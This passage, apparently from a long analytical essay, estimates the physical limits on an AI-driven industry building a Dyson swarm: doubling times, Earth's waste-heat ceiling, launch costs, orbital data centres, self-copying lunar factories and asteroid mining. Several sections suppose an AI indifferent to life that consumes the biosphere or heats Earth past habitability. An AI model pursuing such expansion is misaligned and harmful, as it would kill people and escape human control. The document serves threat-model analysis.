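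Covering every continent with this film at 100 grams per square metre would take 1.5 × 10¹³ kg, which is very little material compared with a swarm. A complete sphere of collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun, with the same mass per square metre, would need nearly 300 million times as much.

### Chips, complex machines and the odds of it happening

The most persistent objection to Binder's figures is about computer chips. Making advanced chips takes a long chain of specialised suppliers, and new plants take years to build. Critics argue that even unlimited spending might not double such an industry every year. Replying on a forum as djbinder, Binder says that chips are too small a share of the capital to hold back the rest, and that an economy can offset long lead times by expanding chip-making early. He concedes that he has not studied this closely and that a bottleneck could be hidden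 inside one of the broad sectors in his tables.

An input-output table measures purchases in dollars, so a cheap part that only one factory can make hardly shows up in it. This is a weakness of the method, because a shortage of that part could still stop growth until someone built a second factory. Such shortages would probably delay the first few doublings more than later ones, since an industry that has learned to copy its rarest machines can do it again.

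Binder is more cautious about doubling in weeks. He thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up with the solar film, but says robots, vehicles and chips might be slower, because they need longer supply chains and their production is much harder to work out from physical principles. If the energy supply could double in 16 days but robot factories needed six months, the whole industry would take about six months to double.

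*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Grilo, 2026) makes a different criticism: Binder shows that such growth is possible but says "very little about its likelihood". This is mostly fair. The calculations assume an AI that can do all the work people do at a competitive cost, so they can't be used to predict whether or when anyone will build one.

Binder answers some of the reasons for expecting slower growth after that point. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people, though this works only if those workers can learn the remaining task. Slow adoption would delay growth by a few years. Governments could restrict growth, but a country that allowed it would soon be much richer and stronger than its neighbours, so a lasting ban would need nearly every country to take part. Such competition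 makes fast growth more likely, but countries have sometimes agreed to give up profitable or powerful technologies, and Binder does not estimate how often such agreements hold.

The conditional result is still useful for judging claims about a swarm, because anyone who imagines an AI taking planets apart has already assumed machines that can work without people. Given such machines, Earth's industry could plausibly double every year or so without new science, and faster growth would depend on new designs.

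### Living matter as feedstock

Nanotechnology, the last of Davidson and Hadshar's stages, might allow much shorter doubling times. The usual evidence is how fast living things grow. The fastest algae and photosynthetic bacteria double every couple of hours in good conditions, and duckweed, a small floating plant, doubles in 1.3 to 4.5 days.

Binder doubts that small size alone would free an industry from the limits on his solar film. Molecular machines that stored electricity overnight or sent it across a continent would need batteries and cables similar to those of any other industry, so they would still take weeks to double. The energy supply might double in a few days, but only if the machines used all their energy where they collected it.

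Organisms grow so fast partly because they start from convenient materials. Animals and microbes that live on food take in sugars and amino acids made by other organisms. Turning these into new tissue takes only a few megajoules per kilogram, while making machinery from rock takes closer to 100. Plants and algae have to make their own sugars, but they get their carbon from the air and their minerals from water, so they don't have to smelt ore.

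Molecular machines or engineered organisms could use the same shortcut by eating the biosphere. Living matter consists largely of reduced carbon, meaning carbon already combined with hydrogen, the form that most plastics and biological molecules require. Converting the carbon in carbon dioxide or carbonate rock to this form takes a great deal of energy. Living matter also contains nitrogen and phosphorus, and it lies all over Earth's surface, so it would not have to be mined.

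However, all living things together have a dry mass of only about 10¹⁵ kg, as much as a rocky asteroid ten kilometres across. Burning it all would release around 1.8 × 10²² joules, enough to run the present world economy for nearly 30 years but less than Earth absorbs from the Sun in two days. The reserves of coal, oil and gas hold about twice as much carbon as living things do. Binder's solar film, storage and wiring, built across every continent, would use only about 2 per cent of those reserves, so an industry of that type would not need to use living matter.

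A complete swarm needs between 10¹⁹ and 10²³ kg, depending on its design. Living matter could supply at most one part in 10,000 of the lightest swarm and one part in 100 million of the heaviest. It also contains little of the metal and silicon that collectors are made of.

Living matter might be useful because machines could multiply quickly on it. Going from 100 tonnes of machines to 10¹⁵ kg takes about 33 doublings, so machines that fed on living matter and doubled every day could do it in roughly a month. After that, they would have to grow more slowly on other materials. They would probably slow down before the month was over. If making each kilogram of machines released 5 MJ of heat, the last daily doubling would release heat at an average of 3 × 10¹⁶ watts, a quarter of the rate at which Earth absorbs energy from sunlight. Reaching all of the material, much of it inside tree trunks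 or spread thinly through the sea, would also take time.

No one knows whether such machines can be built, and an AI that controlled ordinary factories would have less use for them. But people could die this way very early in the process, even if the AI never took Earth's rock. Living things would supply almost none of the bulk material a swarm needs, but an AI might still use them up to save a few months at the start.

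### How much heat Earth can lose

Industry on Earth produces waste heat, and the planet can radiate more heat into space only by getting hotter. How soon this becomes a problem depends on where the energy comes from.

Solar panels on the ground add comparatively little heat, because most of the sunlight they collect would have turned into heat anyway. Balbi and Lingam (2024) point out in *Waste Heat and Habitability* that the extra heat comes from light that the ground would have reflected but a dark panel absorbs. In their simple model, a planet reflects 30 per cent of its sunlight, so perfectly black panels add 0.3 watts of heat for every watt they collect.

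By that calculation, covering all the land with black panels would warm Earth by 8 or 9 °C. This is probably too high, because clouds and air reflect most of the light that Earth sends back to space, and panels on the ground wouldn't change that. Even with less warming, life on land would be in serious trouble because the panels would leave plants in the dark. The panels would supply 6 PW, about 300 times the world's present energy use, or eight doublings. Covering the oceans too would bring the total to around 20 PW, less than two doublings more.

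Growth beyond that has to use energy that would not otherwise have reached Earth's surface, from burning fuel, nuclear fission or fusion, or satellites that beam power to the ground. At 10 petawatts, known fossil fuel reserves would last about seven weeks. If someone made fusion work, the oceans hold enough deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, to supply even several hundred petawatts for hundreds of thousands of years. The limit would then be how much heat the planet can shed.

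Balbi and Lingam calculate the warming by balancing the heat coming in against the heat radiated away. Earth absorbs an average of 238 watts of sunlight per square metre and has a mean surface temperature of 288 kelvin (15 °C). If industry adds Q watts per square metre, then

warming = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^¼ − 1]

Humanity's energy use now heats the Earth by about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added, so direct heating has hardly mattered so far. To check their formula, Balbi and Lingam applied it to the heat that industrial regions may give off in 2100. They got 0.36 to 1.8 °C of warming, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 °C in a detailed climate simulation, which is close enough for estimating the scale of the limit.

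The table turns the formula round to show how much added power produces each amount of warming. The doublings start from today's 20.5 terawatts.

| Effect on Earth | Added power (W) | Doublings from today's energy use |
|---|---|---|
| 6 °C warmer | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 9 |
| 12 °C warmer | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ | 10 |
| 42 °C warmer | 8.8 × 10¹⁶ | 12 |
| Surface at 100 °C, with today's greenhouse effect | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ | 13 |
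| Surface at 100 °C, with nothing trapping heat | 4.4 × 10¹⁷ | 14 |

Balbi and Lingam take 6 °C from a study of how extinctions spread through food webs. The study found that rapid warming of that size might make biodiversity collapse worldwide. At 12 °C, heat stress would make large parts of the world uninhabitable for people. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) gives the same power for 12 °C of warming, about 12 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the top of the atmosphere. At around 42 °C, so much water vapour would rise into the upper atmosphere that Earth would start to lose its oceans to space.

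Long before then, people might not be able to tell whether they had a year left or a decade, since every doubling adds as much heat as all the earlier ones together. *Population Growth* puts the 12 °C limit in about 2370 if energy use grows by 2 per cent a year, and in about 2120 if it grows by 7 per cent. With Binder's present-day methods, an industry would pass 6 °C about 15 to 20 years after full automation, including the slow first two doublings. If energy use then doubled every 16 days after those two, the remaining seven doublings would take less than four months. Either pace requires a large source of power besides the sunlight on the ground.

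None of this need stop an AI that has no use for a living planet. Its machines could work in heat that would kill people, and some factories might run better without water and oxygen corroding them. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) puts the end of growth at a surface temperature of 373 kelvin, the boiling point of water, and calls this the Kelvin Limit. A perfectly black surface at that temperature radiates 1,100 watts per square metre, or 5.6 × 10¹⁷ watts over the whole Earth. Earth already has to radiate away the 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts it absorbs from sunlight, so industry could use the full amount only by shading the planet. Even the full amount is less than 15 doublings above today's energy use.

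An Earth with oceans would reach 373 kelvin at a much lower power than the formula gives, because the formula leaves out the heat trapped by the extra water vapour in warmer air. An AI could avoid this by removing the water or building radiators that stood above most of the atmosphere, but either would be an enormous project.

The boiling point of water is also not a hard limit for machines, although the paper describes it as one. Steel and many ceramics stay solid at far higher temperatures. Since radiated heat rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, a surface at 746 kelvin (473 °C) would shed 16 times as much as one at 373 kelvin (100 °C). That would allow four more doublings, but electronics would have to tolerate the heat or be kept cool by powerful refrigeration. An AI indifferent to life could therefore heat Earth past the habitable limit, but its growth would still be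 limited by how much heat the planet can radiate, and making the planet hotter raises that limit only a little.

Growing from today's energy use to the Sun's full output would take 44 doublings. An industry confined to Earth's surface could complete no more than about 15 of them before it boiled the oceans, because even at 373 kelvin Earth would radiate only about one and a half billionths of the Sun's output. For the other 29, the industry would need to collect energy and shed heat somewhere else.

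## Leaving Earth: launch costs and factories that can copy themselves

An industry that has outgrown Earth can send three kinds of cargo into space: finished goods such as solar panels and computers, raw material for factories in orbit to process, or a seed that grows into an industry at a new site. Launching raw material makes little sense because much of the cargo would be waste rock. Finished goods avoid this waste, and every factory on Earth can help make them, but every additional tonne has to be launched from Earth. A seed needs to be launched only once if its machines can build more of themselves from local rock.

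### What it costs to lift a kilogram

Reaching low Earth orbit takes at least 33 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram, and escaping Earth's gravity takes 63. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 33 MJ of electricity costs less than a dollar, but launching a kilogram costs around $1,500, according to *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study by Forethought, a research group that works on the effects of advanced AI.

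Part of the gap is wasted energy. A rocket has to carry its own propellant, and it burns most of it to lift the rest. SpaceX's Starship, the largest rocket ever flown, uses about 4,500 tonnes of methane and liquid oxygen to put 150 tonnes of cargo into orbit. Roughly a fifth of the propellant is methane, which supplies about 330 MJ per kilogram of cargo, ten times the minimum. But the propellant costs only about $6 per kilogram of cargo, and most of the money goes on rockets that fly once or a few times.

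Starship has two stages, a booster that starts the climb and a ship that reaches orbit. Forethought assumes the pair costs $90 million to build and estimates how the cost of a launch falls as each stage flies more often.

| Flights per booster | Flights per ship | Cost of one launch | Cargo (tonnes) | Cost per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $95 million | 200 | $475 |
| 10 | 1 | $41 million | 180 | $228 |
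| 10 | 10 | $14 million | 150 | $93 |
| 25 | 25 | $7.6 million | 150 | $51 |
| 100 | 100 | $2.9 million | 150 | $19 |

Propellant and ground operations keep SpaceX's own launch costs from falling below about $13 per kilogram, or $10 if a later version of the rocket carries 200 tonnes. Customers might pay much more, since Forethought expects SpaceX to be the only provider of cheap heavy launches for several years.

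Even at the minimum launch cost, rockets would take far too long to lift a swarm from Earth. The lightest complete swarm in the earlier calculations, at one gram per square metre and Mercury's distance from the Sun, weighs 4.2 × 10¹⁹ kg. Solar film covering all of Earth's land would supply 6 petawatts, and at that power it would take more than 70,000 years to make enough methane to lift the swarm. A perfectly efficient launcher would need 14,000 years at the same power. Other energy sources could supply more power, but about nine tenths of the methane's energy would heat the air. The launches would take about 18,000 years even if they released heat fast enough to warm Earth by 12 °C.

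Launching finished goods from Earth could still sustain growth for a while. Forethought estimates that solar arrays like those on SpaceX's newest satellites weigh 17.6 kg per kilowatt. Launching that mass takes 5.7 gigajoules of methane, and the array collects that much energy in 66 days. At the 12 °C limit, rockets could lift enough of these arrays each year to generate 1.3 × 10¹⁷ watts, about as much power as Earth absorbs from the Sun. That is huge by present standards but only one three-billionth of the Sun's output.

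Escaping Earth's gravity is a minor expense for a seed. Suppose the seed weighs 1,000 tonnes, each lander can carry 100 tonnes to the Moon's surface, and each lander needs ten tanker flights to refuel in orbit. Delivering the seed would then take 110 flights and as much energy as the world uses in four and a half minutes. At the per-flight cost of a Starship that flies 25 times, the flights and the ten landers left on the Moon would cost a little over $1 billion in total.

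This would be a large campaign by today's standards. The same 110 flights could put 16,500 tonnes into low orbit. All of SpaceX's Falcon rockets had launched about 7,400 tonnes by the end of March 2026, according to the company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public.

Launching 10,000 tonnes of self-copying machines instead of 100 saves fewer than seven doublings. If the machines double every year, the larger shipment is worth waiting for only if the extra launches take less than about seven years.

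### Data centres in orbit

Computers for AI may be the first goods that companies launch in bulk, because of the solar power available in orbit. A solar panel in a suitable orbit is in sunlight nearly all the time, so it needs no large batteries for the night. It produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground.

Forethought compares the cost of supplying one kilowatt continuously from the ground and from orbit. On the ground, a solar farm with batteries and a backup gas turbine costs $5,590. In orbit, the array costs $1,198 to make, plus the cost of launching 17.56 kg. The totals are equal when launch costs $250 per kilogram. At around $50 per kilogram, a lighter type of array would provide cheaper power than any source on the ground does now.

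A data centre in orbit has to save enough on power to cover its other extra costs. Forethought estimates that one gigawatt of computing costs $36.8 billion over five years at the cheapest kind of site on Earth. In orbit it costs $48.2 billion with launch at $250 per kilogram, $35.0 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50. The computing hardware accounts for $25.6 billion in every case. The two lower estimates also assume servers that are 17 and 54 per cent lighter, respectively, so cheaper launches explain only part of the fall.

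The main handicap of data centres in orbit is that nobody can replace failed processors. About 9 per cent of the processors in a large data centre on Earth fail each year, and technicians swap them. At that rate, a data centre in orbit would lose 38 per cent of its computing power in five years, while the panels and radiators for the failed processors would remain. Forethought includes this loss in its costs, but the true failure rate in orbit could be higher.

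The report forecasts that orbital data centres will probably not provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030, but that space could take much or even most of the new capacity built during the 2030s. Both forecasts assume that AI does not transform the economy in the meantime.

If AI does, the move to space might come later. In a footnote it labels speculative, Forethought suggests that an industry under pressure to grow very fast might first burn as much of Earth's oil and gas as it could. The delay would be short, because the known reserves would run out in less than six years if energy use doubled every year from today's level and fossil fuels supplied all of it.

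The forecast depends heavily on Starship, which first reached orbit in September 2026, after the report appeared in May. On 14 November, a ship returned to its launch site in Texas after 14 orbits, and two mechanical arms on the tower caught it. Marcia Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Catches a Starship*, reports that the flight also released 26 Starlink communications satellites.

The booster from that flight missed its return to the tower and came down in the sea. SpaceX caught boosters on three earlier flights, but it has not yet recovered both stages from one flight to orbit. It also has not shown that one Starship can refuel another in orbit, which any heavy cargo for the Moon will require. To reach Forethought's price of about $100 per kilogram, each ship must fly around ten times, and SpaceX recovered its first ship from orbit only in November.

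### SpaceX's plan for factories on the Moon

SpaceX already proposes to build AI satellites on the Moon, in addition to launching finished goods from Earth. In *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that the company's filing describes factories that would use local material and chips shipped from Earth. A "lunar mass driver" would then launch the satellites. According to SpaceQ, a space news site, the factories would make the heavy parts, which are the solar arrays and radiators.

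The reason is the amount of computing the company wants. Its filing links a lunar presence to "terawatt-scale annual AI compute growth". In Forethought's slower scenario, 1,095 Starship launches carry about four gigawatts of computing, or roughly 41 kg per kilowatt. At that weight, adding a terawatt a year would require launching 41 million tonnes a year, or 750 launches a day.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has not promised to launch that much from Earth. On an investor call in August 2026, he said Starship would one day carry over one million tons a year to orbit and "probably ultimately 10 million" (Kovac, *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*). Satellites would have to become four times lighter for 10 million tons a year to supply a terawatt a year.

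A mass driver would use far less energy. Lifting a kilogram off the Moon takes 2.8 MJ, less than a hundredth of the energy Starship uses to lift one off Earth. With no losses, launching 41 million tonnes a year would take 3.6 gigawatts, the output of a few large power stations. Cargo that can withstand 100 g (100 times Earth's gravity) would need a track about 3 km long to reach the Moon's escape speed. More delicate cargo, limited to 10 g, would need nearly 30 km.

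Building satellites on the Moon would save flights, which is a better argument for it than saving on fuel. By Forethought's figures, propellant makes up about 1 per cent of the cost of a launch when both stages fly once, and 12 per cent when they fly 25 times. This contradicts Patrick Suermann, a professor of construction science, who told Kovac that building on the Moon would be wise because fuel is the most expensive part of a launch.

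Importing the chips could cancel much of that saving. If the imported electronics weighed 1 kg per kilowatt, building a terawatt a year would take a million tonnes of them annually. Landing these on the Moon, at 11 flights per 100 tonnes as before, would take 110,000 flights a year, compared with 274,000 to launch the finished satellites from Earth. The plan makes much more sense if the factories import only bare chips, which might weigh a tenth as much, or if the satellites collect their electronics in orbit.

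None of this exists yet. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) reports that SpaceX warned investors in an earlier version of the filing that its orbital and lunar plans relied on unproven technologies. American law requires such warnings, so this one alone is weak evidence that the plans will fail. NASA has chosen eight companies, including SpaceX, to compete for up to $10 billion of deliveries to a lunar base. Between 2029 and 2032, NASA plans to set up power, cargo transport and communications there, all of which SpaceX's factories would need.

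### Designs for a seed

The SpaceX plan still relies on Earth's chip industry, whereas a true seed would eventually need nothing from Earth. Dyson described such a seed in the 1970 lecture that also introduced his desert machine. In this thought experiment, which Freitas and Merkle quote, a small rocket lands on Enceladus, an icy moon of Saturn. Its cargo copies itself from the local ice and dirt and builds miniature craft with sails driven by sunlight. Each craft carries a block of ice to Mars, and after some years it rains there. Dyson also imagined selling poor countries an "egg machine" that would grow into a complete set of basic industries, but he did not say what the egg would contain.

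A NASA summer study in 1980 tried to design a factory that could copy itself on the Moon. The initial equipment, or seed, would weigh 100 tonnes and was supposed to copy itself in about a year. Some robots would melt the soil to pave a site, and others would dig up more soil for a chemical plant, which would separate out the useful elements. Other sections would make parts and assemble them. A central computer would direct the work, and solar cells on a canopy overhead would supply power.

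Freitas's space probe, from the same year, carried a factory of about 450 tonnes. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, lists its 13 kinds of equipment, which include excavators, haulers, chemical processors, a fabrication laboratory, assembly robots, repair robots and a warehouse. A seed used inside the solar system could leave out the balloons and tankers, which would slowly gather fusion fuel from a giant planet's atmosphere. Ellery also suggests combining several of the other kinds of equipment. For example, a 3D printer can both make and assemble parts, and a factory that makes each part when it is needed doesn't need a warehouse.

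Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, has gone further than most by trying to build some of the parts of a self-copying factory. Ellery argues that any robot is an arrangement of electric motors controlled by a computer, so a 3D printer that could make motors and electronics from local material could also make diggers, chemical plants and more printers. The plan needs only about 20 materials, including iron, aluminium, nickel, tungsten, glass and silicone plastic. A short list matters because each additional material needs its own mining and chemistry.

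Ellery relies mostly on two processes to produce the metals. The carbonyl process passes carbon monoxide over a mixture of metals. Nickel forms a gas at about 55 °C and normal pressure, while cobalt and iron need higher temperatures and pressures, so the factory can draw off each one separately and recover it as pure metal. The FFC process starts with powdered metal oxide in a bath of molten calcium chloride at 900 to 1,000 °C. An electric current pulls the oxygen out of the oxide and leaves metal powder that can go straight into a printer.

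Nobody has built a machine that turns raw rock into a working copy of itself, though researchers have demonstrated some of the steps. Ellery's group has printed a working electric motor, although people still do part of the assembly. It has also deposited molten aluminium on silicone plastic, a step towards printing metal and plastic together, and used an earlier motor with printed gears to make a pair of hinged panels assemble themselves. It has not printed any electronics. The RepRap 3D printer can make many of its own plastic parts, and in a 2002 experiment a small robot assembled a copy of itself from ready-made modules.

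The word "imminent" in Ellery's title is therefore hard to justify. Ellery suggests that a finished machine would copy itself within a few years at most, but the parts that are hardest to build do not yet exist.

Copying errors are a smaller worry. Some critics have argued that faults would accumulate over generations until the machines stopped working. Ellery replies that error-correcting codes can keep the instructions intact through as many copies as the builder wants, and the same codes could limit the number of copies. The limit would apply only to machines whose builder chose to include it.

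### When some parts still come from Earth

Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, gives the closure that the NASA study assumed as 90 to 96 per cent. At the upper end, Earth supplies 4 per cent of the mass of every new machine. This sounds minor, but

total imports = imported share × (final mass − seed mass)

so imports grow as fast as the industry does. The table follows a 100-tonne seed that imports 4 per cent of all new machinery.

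| Doublings | Mass of the industry (tonnes) | Total imports (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 102,000 | 4,100 |
| 20 | 105 million | 4.2 million |
| 30 | 107 billion | 4.3 billion |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

By the sixtieth doubling, Earth would have sent nearly twice the mass of the asteroid belt, but growth would stall long before then. Musk's highest figure for Starship is 10 million tonnes a year, which is generous for deliveries beyond low orbit. If Earth could deliver that much in parts and the industry doubled every year, launches could keep up for 22 years, by which time the industry would weigh 420 million tonnes. After that it could add only 250 million tonnes a year, and turning half of Mercury into machines and collectors would take 660 billion years.

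More launches or a one-time cut in the imported share would not help much. Doubling the number of launches delays the limit by one year, and cutting the imported share a thousandfold, to 0.004 per cent, delays it by ten. Imports stay level only if the imported share halves each time the industry doubles, and completing the swarm requires the share to fall almost to zero.

However, the industry could use some of its 420 million tonnes of machinery to develop ways to make the missing parts. Philip Metzger and three colleagues at NASA modelled this approach for the Moon in 2013. In their model, the first machines are crude and make only simple parts, while the electronics come from Earth. Each generation makes better equipment than the last, until the industry can supply itself completely. People on Earth control the robots at first, and the robots gradually become autonomous.

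In the cheapest version of the model, rockets land 12 tonnes on the Moon over about 20 years, and the equipment there grows to 156 tonnes, including 60 humanoid robots. In a faster version, 41 tonnes of imports lead to as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots. Imports make up 8 per cent of the final mass in the first case and 0.1 per cent in the second. The model assumes that each generation of equipment can make the next, more advanced one, so its results don't show whether the hard parts are feasible.

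Closure involves more than mass. Ellery adds that the machines must collect more energy than they use for mining, refining and building, and must store and copy all the instructions for their own construction. Small chemical losses also matter. If a factory lost one gram of chlorine for each kilogram of metal it made, and could not find more nearby, it would have to import a thousandth of its output by mass in chlorine alone.

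### Ore, furnaces and chips

Marinko, who trained in metallurgy and worked in industrial process engineering, accepts that physics allows self-replicating machines but thinks their supporters skip the hardest part. A description such as "mines local material and builds a copy" leaves out a long chain of processes, several of which depend on things that only Earth provides.

The first of these is separating useful minerals from the rock, which is harder than digging up an asteroid. On Earth, engineers sort crushed rock by letting it settle, floating it in water or using differences in density. These methods need gravity and usually water. Magnetic and electrostatic methods could work without either, but nobody has shown them working in microgravity on an industrial scale, and fine, clingy dust makes both less effective.

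Ellery's carbonyl process resolves part of this objection. It separates iron, nickel and cobalt chemically, so it doesn't need gravity and can start with mixed metals. For rock, Ellery proposes dissolving minerals in hydrochloric acid and recycling the acid, but the design still needs robots to sort the minerals physically first. Processing metal-rich asteroids therefore looks manageable, but processing ordinary rock in very low gravity remains an open problem. The Moon is an easier place to start because its gravity, a sixth of Earth's, is still enough to make material settle.

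Marinko's second concern is that a furnace needs a heat-resistant lining, which takes another furnace to make. A seed could bring its first linings from Earth, but linings wear out, and each new factory needs its own. Marinko knows of no process-by-process study of this problem.

Ellery's materials include alumina, a ceramic that withstands very high temperatures, and the FFC process helps by keeping the metal solid at 1,000 °C or less. Ellery's reaction for extracting silicon from rock needs 1,600 °C. Concentrated sunlight can supply that much heat, but the paper does not explain how the factory would form and fire its linings. One reader of Marinko's article said a chemist friend who had worked on the problem thought it would take a decade or two to solve. This estimate is second-hand, but it is consistent with how few people have worked on the problem.

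Marinko also worries about electrical insulation, since nearly all of it is plastic made from oil and gas. Ellery has a fairly good answer. Silicone plastic can insulate flexible wires, and a factory can make it from silicon and simple gases. Glass and ceramics can insulate everything else. Silicone still needs carbon and hydrogen, so it would be easiest to make where these are common.

Chips are the most serious obstacle. A modern chip plant draws on tens of thousands of specialised inputs, and a single machine for printing the finest patterns weighs more than NASA's 100-tonne seed factory. Ellery proposes printing vacuum tubes instead, the devices that early computers used before transistors. The tubes need only a few materials, such as tungsten, nickel and glass, and can be made under much less exacting conditions.

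Vacuum tubes could probably control a digger or a furnace, but they are poorly suited to running an advanced AI. A leading AI processor from 2022 has 80 billion transistors, and replacing each with a one-gram tube would take 80,000 tonnes of tubes. Ellery hopes to need fewer tubes by using analogue circuits that imitate networks of nerve cells, but these circuits would have to reduce the number by an enormous factor.

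An AI could avoid this for a time by staying on Earth and controlling simple robots by radio. A signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, which is short enough for most factory work. For Mercury the round trip takes about 9 to 25 minutes, so machines there would have to make many more decisions for themselves.

Some of Marinko's other doubts matter less inside the solar system because they concern interstellar probes, whose seeds might weigh only 500 kg and whose machinery would have to survive for tens of thousands of years. A seed for the Moon arrives within days, can receive spare parts and can be much heavier. On the same assumptions as before, landing a 100,000-tonne seed would take 11,000 flights and cost around $110 billion; Forethought's faster scenario has more than 10,000 Starship flights in a single year. A seed that size might include a simplified chip plant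 and many of its suppliers, though nobody has worked out how much such a plant would weigh.

An AI that could do the work of large engineering teams might solve these problems much faster than the few people now working on them. It could also test most of the processes on Earth before launching anything. The lack of a working seed today is therefore weak evidence about how long such an AI would take to build one, but it is a good reason to distrust schedules that assume the first doubling starts the day the rocket lands.

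Until the chips are made off Earth, an expanding AI would also depend on the factories here that make them. That gives it a practical reason not to wreck those factories or the power stations and suppliers they rely on.

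## Mining the Moon and the asteroids

The nearest raw material beyond Earth is on the Moon and in the near-Earth asteroids, whose orbits bring them close to Earth's orbit. The main asteroid belt, between Mars and Jupiter, has far more material than the near-Earth asteroids but is harder to reach.

Engineers measure how hard a trip is by its delta-v, the total change of speed a spacecraft needs. The propellant required grows exponentially with it:

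starting mass / final mass = e^(delta-v / exhaust speed)

Starship's exhaust leaves its engines at about 3.7 km/s. At that exhaust speed, a craft in low Earth orbit has to weigh about 5 tonnes for every tonne it lands on the Moon, and 17 tonnes for every tonne it delivers to Ceres, counting the empty craft as part of the delivered mass.

| | Moon | Near-Earth asteroids | Main belt |
|---|---|---|---|
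| Delta-v from low Earth orbit | about 6 km/s | 3.8 km/s and up, median 6.65 | 6.8 km/s and up, median 10; Ceres about 10.5 |
| Travel time | 3 to 5 days | months to a year or more | 9 to 18 months to the easiest; Ceres about 16 |
| Total mass | 7.35 × 10²² kg | about 4.4 × 10¹⁶ kg | 2.39 × 10²¹ kg |
| Sunlight | 1,361 W/m², with two-week nights | close to 1,361 W/m² for Earth-like orbits | about 178 W/m² at Ceres |
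| Surface gravity (Earth = 1) | 0.17 | about 0.001 or less | 0.03 at Ceres |
| Signal there and back | 2.6 seconds | seconds to about half an hour | 30 to 60 minutes at Ceres |

The near-Earth delta-v figures come from a catalogue used by Elvis (2013), *How Many Ore-Bearing Asteroids?*, and the general belt figures come from Taylor, McDowell and Elvis (2018), *A Delta-V map of the known Main Belt Asteroids*. The two lists are hard to compare because Taylor and colleagues designed their method for the belt, and it gives near-Earth asteroids a median delta-v of 9.2 km/s instead of 6.65 km/s.

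The lowest figures for the belt are also a poor guide. Of nearly 600,000 belt asteroids, Taylor and colleagues found only 96 within 7.5 km/s. The easiest orbits a fifth farther from the Sun than Mars does, and the 19 easiest are all at most 5 km across. A builder who wants bulk material has to go to the big asteroids. According to *Mass Inventory of the Solar System Beyond the Sun*, the four largest (Ceres, Vesta, Pallas and Hygiea) hold 62 per cent of the belt's mass.

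The tilt of an asteroid's orbit relative to Earth's can matter more than the asteroid's distance. *The Interplanetary Habitable Zone* (2026) gives the delta-v for changing the tilt of an orbit as 2v sin(tilt/2), where v is the orbital speed. In the middle of the belt, where asteroids move at about 18 km/s, a change of 10 degrees takes 3.2 km/s. Pallas's orbit is tilted by 35 degrees, and a change that large would take nearly 11 km/s.

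The Moon is the better first site for a seed, mainly because it is close enough for radio control and quick deliveries of spare parts. Launch windows for the easiest belt asteroids come only every year and a half to two years. The long lunar night is a drawback, but a few high places near the poles are in sunlight for most of the year.

### Near-Earth asteroids

Elvis estimated that 10 near-Earth asteroids are worth mining for platinum and similar metals. He started with 20,000 asteroids at least 100 metres across. About 4 per cent are metallic, half of those are rich enough, and 2.5 per cent of those are within 4.5 km/s of low Earth orbit. The same method gives 18 water-rich asteroids at least 100 metres across, and about 9,000 if the minimum is 18 metres.

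These numbers are very sensitive to the delta-v limit. Raising it to 5.7 km/s increases the platinum count tenfold. The 2.5 per cent also comes from asteroids mostly smaller than 100 metres. By Elvis's figures, only 0.1 per cent of larger asteroids are that easy to reach, and he thinks the larger ones better represent the whole population. Using 0.1 per cent instead brings both counts for large asteroids below one.

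Elvis counts only asteroids that a company could mine at a profit. An AI building a swarm would not need to sell platinum, so it would care more about the total mass within reach. Sanchez and McInnes (2011), in *An Asteroid Resource Map for Near-Earth Space*, calculated how much material a builder could bring into a loose orbit around Earth for a given delta-v. Their delta-v covers moving the material but not the trip out to it.

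At 100 metres per second, the average mass within reach is 6.4 million tonnes. The builder would probably get much less, because a few large asteroids hold most of the mass and the average includes a small chance that one of them has a convenient orbit. The largest object within reach is most likely about 24 metres across and would weigh 19,000 tonnes. Many of these captures depend on waiting for the asteroid and Earth to line up. If the builder can wait only ten years, the likely size of the largest object falls to 13 metres.

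Material must reach 2.37 km/s to escape the Moon's gravity, and at that speed all of the Moon's mass is available in principle. Sanchez and McInnes estimate the total mass of near-Earth asteroids at 4.4 × 10¹⁶ kg. The top five metres of the Moon's surface have about seven times that mass.

Other sources give very different totals. Project Dyson's *Beyond Asteroid ISRU* (2026), a literature review by volunteers who want to build a swarm, lists 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ kg for the carbon-rich near-Earth asteroids alone. Taylor and colleagues write that the belt has a million times the mass of the near-Earth objects, but the masses in the table give a ratio of 54,000. Sanchez and McInnes call their total conservative because the three largest known objects may weigh 5 × 10¹⁶ kg by themselves. Even twice their total would be about 0.2 per cent of the mass of the lightest complete swarm in the earlier calculations.

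That 4.4 × 10¹⁶ kg, made into iron film a thousandth of a millimetre thick and placed at Earth's distance from the Sun, would still catch 7.6 × 10²¹ watts of sunlight, about 370 million times the world's present energy use. Near-Earth asteroids could support a great deal of early growth, but an industry that doubled every year would use them up within a few decades.

### Digging into loose rubble

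Miners would know little about most asteroids before reaching them. Graps, Blondel and colleagues (2016), in *ASIME 2016 White Paper*, write that ordinary telescope surveys give an asteroid's width only to within a factor of three, and so its mass only to within a factor of 27. Reflected sunlight gives clues only to the minerals in the top few thousandths of a millimetre, and asteroids that look alike can match several kinds of meteorite.

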